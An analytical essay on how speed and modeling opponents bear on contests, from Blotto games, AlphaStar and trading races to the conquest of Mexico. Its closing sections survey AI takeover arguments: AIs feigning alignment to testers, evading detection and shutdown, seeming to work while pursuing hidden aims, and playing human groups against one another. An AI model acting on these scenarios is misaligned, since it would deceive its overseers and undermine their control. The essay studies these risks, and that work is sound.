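In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011), 128 students played a game in which one side divided 200 tokens among eight fields and the other divided 120. Game theory predicts that the stronger side will win 70% of the fields, and it won 71%. The weaker players often left some fields empty, as the theory predicts, while the stronger players usually put tokens on every field.

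The students did not randomize perfectly. Stronger players sent exactly the same number of tokens to a field as in the previous round 52% of the time when they met a different opponent each round, but 18% of the time when they faced the same opponent throughout. For weaker players, the rate fell from 36% to 24%. Players who varied their allocations less tended to win fewer fields. People evidently became less predictable when an opponent could study them, although they might have learned this from losing rather than from thinking about what the opponent expected. The stronger side's average share was almost the same in both conditions (70% and 71%), so these habits barely affected how much an advantage in tokens helped.

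Chowdhury and colleagues also tested a version in which the larger force on a field doesn't always win it. Instead, a player's chance of winning a field equals that player's share of the tokens there. The best plan for both sides is to divide their tokens equally among the fields, and neither loses anything by announcing it. With 25 tokens against 15 on every field, the stronger side should win 62.5% of the fields, and in the experiment it won 64%. The danger of being predictable therefore depends partly on the rules. When one extra token decides a field, an opponent who knows the plan can win fields by the smallest possible margin. Knowing the plan helps much less when an extra token only slightly improves the odds.

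A language model that had to choose an allocation directly did badly in tests by Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*.

Kempinski and colleagues repeatedly asked Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, how it would divide its troops. Of the 13 allocations it favored, 12 were easy to beat. The two most common left two fields empty, so they could draw at best. Asking the model to predict its opponent first helped somewhat but didn't produce consistently strong play. The researchers describe its play as exploitable, though its choices were so close to random that it was hard to gain much of an advantage over it.

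They then had the model improve its plans by simulating games against its own earlier ones. When it responded only to its latest plan, as in level-k, its plans cycled. Each new plan beat the last one but could lose to older ones, and by the end an opponent who knew the plan could have won every game. When it responded to a mixture of all its earlier plans, which is closer to a cognitive hierarchy, it became much harder to exploit. Llama-2-70B is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

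### Catching a slower target

Speed has a threshold too, as a chase shows. Suppose Anna chases Ben on open ground, starting a distance $d$ away. She runs at speed $v$ and he runs at a lower speed $w$. At each moment she runs towards where he is, without trying to guess where he is going.

Let $r$ be the distance between them and $\theta$ the angle between Ben's direction and the line from Anna to Ben. Her running shortens the gap at speed $v$, and his running lengthens it by $w\cos\theta$, so

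$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -v + w\cos\theta \le -(v-w).$$

The gap shrinks by at least $v-w$ every second because $\cos\theta$ is never more than 1. Anna therefore catches Ben within

$$\frac{d}{v-w}$$

seconds, whatever he does. He may know exactly how she chooses her direction and plan his route around it, but the best he can do is run straight away from her and use up the full time.

Suppose Anna and Ben start 100 m apart, and she runs straight towards him at 6 m/s while he runs at 5 m/s. She is certain to catch him within 100 seconds. If he runs in a straight line at right angles to the line between them at the start, she follows a curve and catches him sooner. Let $r$ be the distance between them and $p$ be how far ahead of her he is in the direction he is running. At the start, $p$ is 0, so $6r + 5p$ is 600. It falls by $6^2 - 5^2 = 11$ every second and reaches 0 when she catches him, so the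 chase takes 600/11, or about 55 seconds.

If Anna correctly predicts that Ben will keep going straight, she can run to the point where their paths will meet. She covers $6t$ metres while he covers $5t$, and these distances form a right-angled triangle with the original 100 m:

$$(6t)^2 = 100^2 + (5t)^2.$$

This gives $t \approx 30$ seconds. Anticipation saves her about 25 seconds, but she catches him either way.

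Running to a predicted meeting point can also backfire. Suppose Ben sees where she is heading and turns round at the start, and she runs to the meeting point without checking. He is about 300 m away when she arrives, and she needs roughly another five minutes to catch him. Simply chasing him would have taken 55 seconds. A sensible runner would look up and correct her course, but the simple chase has the advantage of not relying on a forecast.

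Anticipation decides the outcome when there is a deadline. If Ben is 40 seconds from a house he can lock, Anna catches him if she heads him off but not if she chases him. Anticipation also matters if Anna is the slower runner, because Ben can stay ahead of her forever on open ground. She has to work out where he needs to go and get there first, like the pursuer waiting at one of the three bridges.

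### How fast AlphaStar could act

*StarCraft II* is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Players can't see most of what the opponent is doing, so they have to scout and guess. They also have to give many commands quickly, and a player who controls individual units well can beat a larger army.

In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and MaNa and beat each of them five games to none. TLO was playing a faction he did not specialize in. DeepMind had limited how fast the program could act, but many players thought it had won through superhuman speed and precision.

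The usual measure of speed, actions per minute, seemed to favor DeepMind's side of the argument. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and its rate over its fastest five seconds was 495 to his 615. But *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) points out that MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where nearly every action counted.

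Korzekwa compared this with 15 games between professionals. In combat, the professionals' peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 commands per minute, and none clearly exceeded about 450 useful ones. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in each of its wins over MaNa and made no misclicks. It could also see everything visible on the map at once, while people have to move a camera. Korzekwa concluded that the program probably won through speed, but found this harder to establish than many critics supposed, partly because useful actions are hard to separate from idle ones.

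Speed alone can't have been enough. The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* points out that earlier programs had no speed limit and still weren't competitive. Some made tens of thousands of actions per minute, but *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that none had beaten a professional, or even a strong amateur. AlphaStar had learned from human games and from playing against other versions of itself, so it had a reasonable strategy that its speed could make more effective.

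DeepMind then tightened the limits with TLO's help (DeepMind, 2019). The new version could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, had to use a camera, and reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds. It still ranked above 99.8% of players in the game's European rankings. Vice quoted TLO as saying it had excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman".

This is the better test of whether a program needs superior speed to beat people, and it suggests that AlphaStar could beat nearly everyone without it. But placing above 99.8% of ranked players doesn't show that it could beat the best professionals. Its opponents also had little chance to adapt, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure how well people could exploit it over repeated games. There were signs that people could exploit it. In January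 2019, MaNa won a live game against a version with a camera by finding a situation in which it managed its army badly, though that version had also had less training. In games that people later attributed to AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it wall itself into its own base and stick with failing tactics.

Nobody tested the same program against professionals at different speeds, so how much speed contributed to the first victories is unknown. Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions under different limits on how fast they could act, and tested them against other programs. Both tightening and loosening the limits made the programs worse. The researchers suspect that a program allowed to act faster spends its training perfecting its control of individual units and learns less about strategy.

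AlphaStar had no separate component for modeling its opponent, although its network may have learned to predict what opponents tend to do. Like the poker programs, it did much of its work before the match. Some versions were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones, which then learned to fix them.

### Races on the stock exchange

In some financial market contests, speed matters much more than strategy. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share in London for £10.00, and news from Chicago makes the share worth £10.01. Until the firm cancels its offer, anyone can buy the share for less than it is worth. Several fast firms see the news at almost the same time and send orders to buy, while the seller tries to cancel. The exchange handles messages one by one, so the firm whose message it handles first wins. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*.

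Researchers had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data records the order that succeeded but not the attempts that came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange for *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*. According to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, their data included 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015.

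Aquilina and colleagues found that shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of all trading in these shares. They estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

A firm can win a race to accept an offer without knowing anything about the person who made it. It needs to know that the price is out of date, which all its rivals also know, and get its message in first. Understanding the seller perfectly would not help if the firm's message arrived a hundredth of a second late.

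But the advantage depends on being faster than the others, and a few firms are about equally fast. The six most active firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were mostly racing one another. They keep spending on microwave links and computers close to the exchange, largely because their rivals do. Luck also plays a part. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after a loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first.

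Slower traders can't win these races, but they can adjust their prices. They know that fast firms will sometimes take their offers before they can change them, so they can ask slightly more for shares they sell and pay slightly less for shares they buy. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races account for about a third of the gap between the prices at which people can buy and sell, so ordinary investors bear some of the cost.

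### Where speed doesn't help

Anna won every round of matching pennies only because her speed let her see Ben's penny first. If both pennies stay hidden until the end and Ben chooses by coin toss, thinking faster doesn't help her. The same is true of Colonel Blotto when both sides commit their troops at once. In a contest with a single simultaneous move, speed helps only if it lets one side see the other's move first or work out a better plan before the deadline.

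An exchange could remove the advantage of speed by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would make no difference. Firms would have to compete by offering better prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races in this way would cut what investors pay through the gap between buying and selling prices by 17%.

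Thinking fast is also of limited use when acting is slow. Suppose each step of a plan takes a time $D$ to decide and a time $P$ to carry out. Someone who decides $k$ times faster completes the plan faster by a factor of

$$\frac{D+P}{D/k+P},$$

which can never exceed $1 + D/P$. If a commander spends one hour deciding and nine hours moving troops, even instant decisions make the whole operation only 11% faster. If it takes nine hours to decide and one to act, instant decisions make it ten times faster. A rapid thinker therefore has a much bigger advantage in trading or computer games than in building a factory or growing a crop, unless the extra thinking finds a quicker way to do the work.

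Finally, opponents may refuse to engage. Anna is certain to catch Ben on open ground, but not if he gets behind a locked door. Traders can withdraw their offers when they expect a race, and a small army can avoid battle with a larger one, as many have done. Anna needs more than speed or numbers to work out how to make Ben come out. She could wait until he runs out of food, if she has time, or offer him something he wants, which requires finding out what that is.

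## Wars between unequal sides and the conquest of Mexico

Lanchester's equations imply that an army three times the size of its opponent should almost always win. In over a quarter of the wars of the last two centuries where one side had roughly that advantage or more, that side failed to win.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, took his cases mainly from Correlates of War, a standard database of wars. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong countries usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. A war therefore qualifies if one side has a little over three times the other's population and a little over three times its soldiers. In the Vietnam War, the United States had about ten times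 North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops, which gives a ratio of 49 to 1 after halving.

The stronger side won 71.5% of the 200 wars covered by Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title, but its win rate fell steadily over time. The last column, from the 2001 article, shows how often the two sides fought in opposite ways.

| Period | Wars won by the stronger side | Wars fought with opposite approaches |
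|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

In the article, he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so some of these losses were only failures to win.

### When the weaker side avoids battle

Arreguín-Toft divides strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and indirect ones, which aim to destroy its will to fight. A strong attacker can attack the opposing army directly or use what he calls barbarism, which mostly means systematic violence against civilians. A weak defender can fight the attacking army directly or wage guerrilla war. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both took the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they took opposite approaches.

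His explanation is that people in a much stronger country expect a quick victory, and the longer they wait for it, the more likely they are to give up. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others.

He also writes that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, so a side that can predict its opponent's strategy has a much better chance of winning. This resembles hide-and-seek, but armies can't switch strategies as easily as Ben can switch hiding places. The US Army, for example, had trained and equipped itself for a war in Europe, and guerrillas need somewhere safe to retreat to and civilians willing to help them. A weak army can also take up guerrilla warfare simply because it keeps losing battles, without a theory of what its enemy believes.

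In Vietnam, however, both sides forecast the other's will. The United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 on the assumption that it would stop supporting the war in the South if it suffered enough. North Vietnam's leaders expected American public opinion to force a withdrawal eventually. They were right, even though Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had defeated them militarily by 1969. Their forecast was only order 1, and it would have been useless to a government unwilling to wait and accept enormous losses.

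Weaker sides can also misjudge their opponents. After the British captured the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in 1900, the Boer commanders were almost evenly split on whether to surrender. They chose guerrilla warfare, which left their families within British reach, because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British put the families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost.

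In the Caucasus, Russia eventually won with a method that relied less on prediction. Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns and disappeared into the forest before the Russians could respond. The Russians eventually cut down thousands of trees and brought up heavy artillery to destroy the mountain strongholds. They no longer had to guess where the next ambush would be, but the war took almost 30 years.

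### Doubts about the pattern

The figures for each half-century imply that only about 22 of 170 wars involved opposite approaches, so the 63% rests on few cases. The change in strategies also explains little of the trend. If stronger sides had always won 76% of wars with the same approach and 37% of wars with opposite approaches, the growing share of opposite-approach wars would have lowered their success rate from about 74% to 67%. It actually fell from 88% to 49%, so something else must have made wars harder for them to win.

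Some of the coding is questionable too. Arreguín-Toft counted strategic bombing as barbarism only if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after damage reports had cast serious doubt on the campaign. His theory predicts that barbarism fails against a direct defense, but in these cases early signs of failure help determine whether a campaign counts as barbarism. When strategies changed during a war, he classified the war by the last pair of strategies the two sides used. He argues that this makes the test harder for his theory, because it hides failures that the stronger side later corrected.

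In a review of *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Souva (2007) raised the more general problem that countries don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, the type of government and the leader all influence the choice and may also influence who wins. For example, democracies might be less willing to use barbarism, in which case the type of government would partly explain the results that Arreguín-Toft attributes to strategy.

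Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, objected that his list mixes four kinds of conflict. They looked only at guerrilla wars, 286 in all, and found a similar decline. Great powers won 81% of them before the First World War and 40% after it. Lyall and Wilson mainly blame mechanization, and found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, and so learned a lot about local loyalties and quarrels. Modern armies bring their supplies from home, so they have less contact with local people and struggle to tell insurgents from everyone else.

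If Lyall and Wilson are right, even a much stronger army needs to understand the people it is fighting among. But these armies mainly lacked knowledge of who supported whom, which they could have gathered without working out what the insurgents expected them to do next.

Arreguín-Toft's measure of strength also leaves out technology. He lists the Second Opium War and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894 to 1895 as defeats for the stronger side. Britain and France won the first and Japan won the second, so the stronger side by his measure must have been China, with its huge population. If one counts only the Spaniards, the same measure would make the Spanish conquest of Mexico look like one of the most lopsided upsets in history.

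### How Tenochtitlan fell

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 without proper authority from his superiors. He had about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to Kokotajlo (2020) in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. His target was the empire of the Mexica, usually called the Aztecs, which had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake. According to the London Review of Books' *The Conquest of Mexico*, the city had about 200,000 inhabitants, more than Naples or Constantinople at the time.

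The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the city, and they later took him prisoner. In 1520, Cortés left to fight a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, defeated it and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the city attacked dancers at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fled at night with heavy losses.

They took refuge in Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Mexica. Smallpox, which seems to have arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, then spread through the region and killed Moctezuma's successor. In May 1521, Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The city fell that August.

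By these very rough numbers, Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking army, so five hundred men did not defeat an empire in battle by themselves. By the end, the two armies were perhaps similar in size, and the attackers had steel, horses and cannons.

### Did Cortés win by understanding his opponents?

The best-known argument that Cortés modeled his opponents' minds comes from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov. His *La conquista de América*, first published in 1982 and known in English as *The Conquest of America*, attributes the Spanish victory to skill with signs. In Todorov's account, the Spaniards thought of communication as something between people, while the Mexica looked to the world for guidance, through omens and prophecies. Todorov argues that Cortés gathered information, adapted and improvised, but that the Mexica believed the Spaniards were gods and could not respond well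 to something so new. If this is right, Cortés is a striking example of planning theory of mind, since he found out what his opponents believed and used it against them.

In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) argues that the evidence for this paralysis is poor. Cortés's letters are the only surviving documents that were certainly written at the time by someone who was there, and in them he never claims that anyone took him for a god. His former secretary, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first people to print the claim, in 1552.

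The main Indigenous source is the *Florentine Codex*, which the Spanish friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Indigenous students from interviews with old men in the 1550s. These men could have fought in the war as young men, and the later part of the story reads like a military record. But they would not have attended Moctezuma's private councils, and the part about his terror and the omens reads like a fable.

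There are also reasons to doubt the story that Cortés was taken for the returning god Quetzalcoatl. The full version did not appear until the 1560s. It depends on Cortés landing in exactly the right year, yet in the Florentine Codex people also take an earlier Spanish explorer for Quetzalcoatl in 1518. Townsend suggests that Sahagún's students might have liked stories of omens because they came from the families of priests and nobles whom people blamed for failing to foresee the invasion. In these stories, their relatives had foreseen it.

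Townsend thinks technology mattered most, and she includes ships, navigation, printing and horses as well as weapons. She argues that the Mexica quickly recognized the technological gap and responded intelligently. On this account, the Mexica understood their situation fairly well and lost anyway, which counts against the idea that modeling minds decided the war.

The historian Matthew Restall, who also puts more weight on disease and Indigenous allies, doubts the traditional story because of its sources. According to The New York Review of Books, he treats European accounts of the conquest as "mythistories", based on real events but shaped for political gain. Much of the evidence for Cortés's insight comes from Cortés himself. He had disobeyed his superiors and needed the king's approval, so he had a strong reason to present himself as in control of events.

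The uprising also suggests that the Spaniards understood less than Todorov's account implies. Cortés's men provoked it, and whatever hold he had over Moctezuma did not stop it. Cortés won only after returning with a huge allied army.

In *The Morality of Conquest*, Todorov called both the Spaniards' technical superiority and their faster psychological adaptation "incontestable". The 16th-century essayist Montaigne had argued that the Spaniards would have had no sure path to victory without their tricks, their weapons and the shock of their arrival. Todorov objected that these advantages grew out of Spanish society as a whole, so nobody can subtract them one at a time.

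That objection would rule out removing only the modeling and keeping everything else the same, as researchers did with hide-and-seek programs. The objection goes too far for horses and swords, which can change hands. It is more persuasive for Cortés's understanding of Mexico, because much of it came from the allies who also supplied most of his army.

### Malintzin and the Tlaxcalans

Cortés needed interpreters to speak with the people of Mexico. Malintzin, also known as Doña Marina or La Malinche, was a native speaker of Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, and had learned Mayan while enslaved on the Gulf coast. In 1519, Maya leaders who had lost a battle to Cortés gave him twenty women, including her. At first she translated between Nahuatl and Mayan, and a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya translated between Mayan and Spanish. She soon learned Spanish and could translate without him.

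Everything that Cortés learned by talking to the Mexica therefore passed through her. She could explain which threats or promises would work and decide how to phrase what each side said. Spanish accounts also credit her with discovering a planned ambush in the city of Cholula, where the Spaniards and their allies then massacred many people. Historians disagree about whether there was a plot. If there was one, she was responsible for the best-known example of the Spaniards anticipating an enemy.

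She left no account of her own, so her aims are hard to judge. She had little reason to be loyal to the Mexica and a strong reason to make herself indispensable to the people who now controlled her life. Cortés relied on her to understand his opponents, and she may have used that reliance to gain a status otherwise closed to enslaved women.

The Tlaxcalans had clearer aims. Their state was independent, but the Mexica had surrounded it and cut off much of its trade. They fought the Spaniards for several weeks in 1519, failed to destroy them, and then allied with them. Neither side needed recursive modeling to see what it could gain, since the Tlaxcalans' hatred of the Mexica was well known and Spanish horses and steel would clearly be useful against them.

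The Tlaxcalans' choice mattered most in July 1520, when Cortés arrived in Tlaxcala after losing many of his men. The Mexica reportedly offered the Tlaxcalans peace if they turned on him, and they could probably have killed him, but they decided to continue the war against the Mexica. By then they had good reason to regard the Spaniards as the junior partner, and they may well have done so.

Tlaxcala's leaders were right about how to defeat the Mexica, but they may have misjudged what would happen afterwards. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala kept some self-government and special privileges, but it became part of a Spanish colony. To foresee this, its leaders would have needed to know how many more Spaniards would cross the ocean and how many of their own people would die of disease, which they couldn't have learned from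 understanding Cortés's mind.

The alliance makes it hard to separate modeling from resources. Cortés had far more troops at the end than at the beginning because he had persuaded people to join him. That took some understanding of them, but mostly they had to want something he could help them get.

### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Kokotajlo used the conquest to challenge the view that an AI would have to be more powerful than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. He also cited two other cases. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, ambushed and captured its emperor, and ruled through him for months. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

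Kokotajlo thinks better technology can't be the whole explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo attributes the rest to cunning, which he thinks came from experience. Pizarro probably knew how Cortés had handled Moctezuma, but the Inca emperor had no similar example to learn from.

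Readers replied that Kokotajlo had underestimated disease. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* similarly argues that the epidemic left the Mexica unable to defend themselves. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, that a large army still had to fight its way into the city, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. For a time he limited his claim to periods of chaos and disruption, but he dropped the limit after reading several history books. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that his overall opinion had not changed.

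Kokotajlo's answer rebuts the claim that disease explains everything, but the Afonso case is weaker than it looks, because Afonso set out to hold ports rather than conquer whole empires, and Portuguese ships were unusually good. Other readers thought Kokotajlo had understated the technological gap in the Americas, especially the effect of cavalry on soldiers who had never faced horses.

The conquistadors had some large failures, though Kokotajlo also says they had few to set against their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later invaded Florida. About 300 of his men marched inland, and four survived. Narváez had plenty of experience, steel and horses, but he found no wealthy empire whose discontented neighbors would fight for him.

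The use of allies is the most important feature that could carry over to AI. An AI system with few resources might gain many by helping one group of people against another, and each group might believe that it was the one using the AI. The system might not need to be good at reading people if it had someone like Malintzin to do it. Testing its social skills without human help would then underestimate what it could do with that help. People might also misjudge an AI system because its goals or abilities were unlike those of any earlier opponent.

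Other features of the conquests carry over less well to AI. An AI system would not bring an epidemic with it by accident. Capturing one leader would probably give it less control over a modern state than Pizarro gained over the Inca empire. One of Kokotajlo's readers asked why small groups don't conquer countries today, and suggested that powerful states would punish them for it. The conquistadors could also live off the land, while an AI system needs electricity and computers, which those states could cut off, at least until it had its own supply or people willing to protect it.

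Humans and an AI would also start with different knowledge of each other than Cortés and the Mexica did. Cortés arrived knowing almost nothing about Mexico, while a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But developers can test an AI system many times before they release it, whereas the Mexica had no chance to study Cortés before he landed.

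## What arguments about AI takeover assume about modeling people

Developers can test an AI system's social skills before release, but how much a poor result should reassure anyone depends on what a takeover would require. The best-known arguments that people could lose control to AI differ on this. In some, the AI has to fool people who are watching for deception, while in another nobody is trying to take control.

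### Bostrom and the six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. They are improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so a model that merely out-argues champion debaters would not qualify.

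Strategizing includes overcoming opposition, and social manipulation includes winning support and escaping human control, so both seem to require modeling people. But an AI doesn't have to start with either skill. If it is good enough at AI research, it may be able to give itself the social skills it lacks.

In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that improves itself until it is far more capable than they are. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and later acts openly. It most needs to model people's minds while it is pretending, because it has to track what they believe about its goals, which is order-2 modeling. By the time it acts openly, it may be so powerful that their beliefs hardly matter.

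The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their enormous power over other animals, but Davis pointed out that the much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent computer might be less like a human among mice than like an elephant among mice. If so, it could understand people very well and still lack the means to defeat them.

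### Carlsmith and strategic awareness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assumes less about an AI's ability to model people. The systems that worry him make and carry out plans, and they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also have *strategic awareness*, which means they plan using models of the world that represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo is not strategically aware, because it models only the game.

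Strategic awareness does not require recursive modeling. A system could answer the question about being turned off with an order-0 rule about behavior, such as that people usually cut the power to machines that resist them. Carlsmith requires a system's model to predict well but sets no conditions on how it works inside. Persuasion is only one of the abilities on his list, so a system could also qualify through hacking or engineering.

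Carlsmith's explanation of why people might release a dangerous system involves recursive modeling. An AI that wants to be deployed has reason to behave as its testers hope and to convince them that it shares their goals. The testers know this, so the AI also has reason to make them think they have solved the problem of deceptive AI. That means managing their beliefs about whether it is trying to mislead them, which is at least order 2 modeling.

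Training might produce the same behavior without any such reasoning. Carlsmith notes that if developers penalize an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they detect, and that the training itself may teach it which lies those are. Such an AI could fool its testers out of habit, much as the poker programs learned to bluff without modeling any particular opponent.

Carlsmith hopes that early systems will misbehave in ways people can notice and contain, which he calls *warning shots*. An AI that misjudges what people will detect is more likely to give such a warning. As AIs get better at forecasting detection, there should be fewer incidents even if their goals haven't improved, so a fall in incidents could mean the problem is going away or the AIs have become more careful. He adds that the period of obvious misbehavior could be very short. An AI that understands why power is useful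 may understand almost as soon why it should avoid getting caught.

In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He does not think an AI seeking power would necessarily get it, since that also depends on the opposition.

### Karnofsky and the several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could run a great many copies on the same machines.

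He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ operations and that one copy needs $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run the system for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds},$$

or roughly 300 million years, which is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for human-level AI arriving around 2036, and Karnofsky says that a later date would make the number larger. He also simply assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it.

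One of these premises looks much less speculative in 2026 than it did in 2022. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they still can't do everything a remote worker can. The number of copies is more doubtful, because nobody has trained a model with close to $10^{30}$ operations. If $10^{26}$ were enough and each copy needed as much computation to run as Karnofsky assumed, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies for a year. So if AI reaches human level early and with less training computation, fewer copies can run at first, unless the developer has far more computers than it used for training.

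Working-age people would outnumber even 300 million AI copies by about 16 to one, so the copies would not begin with an advantage so overwhelming that their opponents' plans were irrelevant. Karnofsky expects them to multiply by earning money, renting more computers and finding ways to run more copies on each computer, but people could still switch them off during this period.

He answers that the AIs would find somewhere safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, or seem to do their assigned work while pursuing something else. To deceive people for long, they would have to predict what people will notice and how they will explain it. So the argument requires modeling people while the AIs are still vulnerable, and the AIs' numbers could replace that modeling only later.

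Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AIs to be unusually good at modeling people, since he assumes roughly human abilities throughout. How much modeling they need also depends on the method. To make someone a genuine offer, an AI mostly has to know what that person wants, as Cortés and the Tlaxcalans knew of each other. Karnofsky thinks AIs could defend territory fairly easily if people had already put them in charge of enough military equipment. They would then have much less need to deceive anyone.

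### Kulveit and colleagues on losing control without an opponent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI is plotting against them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can buy what they want because somebody needs their work.

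If AI does the work better or more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

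This can happen without any AI anticipating anyone's resistance. A company that replaces its accountants with software is not trying to outguess the accountants. Some modeling would probably occur, for example when companies lobby against limits on automation, but human lobbyists could do that, and each company would only be protecting its own profits.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop the loss of control, because trouble in one area weakens the remedies in others. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from automation would have more and more money to spend on influencing those laws and public opinion. Economic growth could also keep people from noticing the loss of control for a long time.

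*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a substantial assumption, because people who have lost their jobs but still have votes can adapt too, and they might interrupt that progress before they lose the power to do so.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on predicting the winner

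Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. An essay critical of the book, reproduced in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, calls it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The book argues that people can often predict who will win a contest without predicting how. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing but can't predict the winning moves, because that would require playing as well as the grandmaster. In the same way, someone may have good reason to think a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity without being able to describe how.

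The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses the chess program AlphaZero as an example. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters before they won one, even if they worked together and took a day over each move.

This argument doesn't establish what an AI needs to know about people, because it is only about what people need to know about the AI. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and doesn't need to consider what a human opponent believes. If a struggle with humanity were like chess, an AI could win it without modeling minds. But chess is unlike such a struggle in that both players can see the whole board, and neither can add a piece, change the rules or shut the other down.

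*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn chess positions that the program Stockfish wrongly evaluates as wins for itself. Stockfish still beats any human, and the post concludes that an AI would not have to surpass people at every task to take over the world. Poor social modeling could be a harmless gap like Stockfish's or a serious one like KataGo's, depending on whether people can steer the contest towards situations that expose it and whether they have more than one try.

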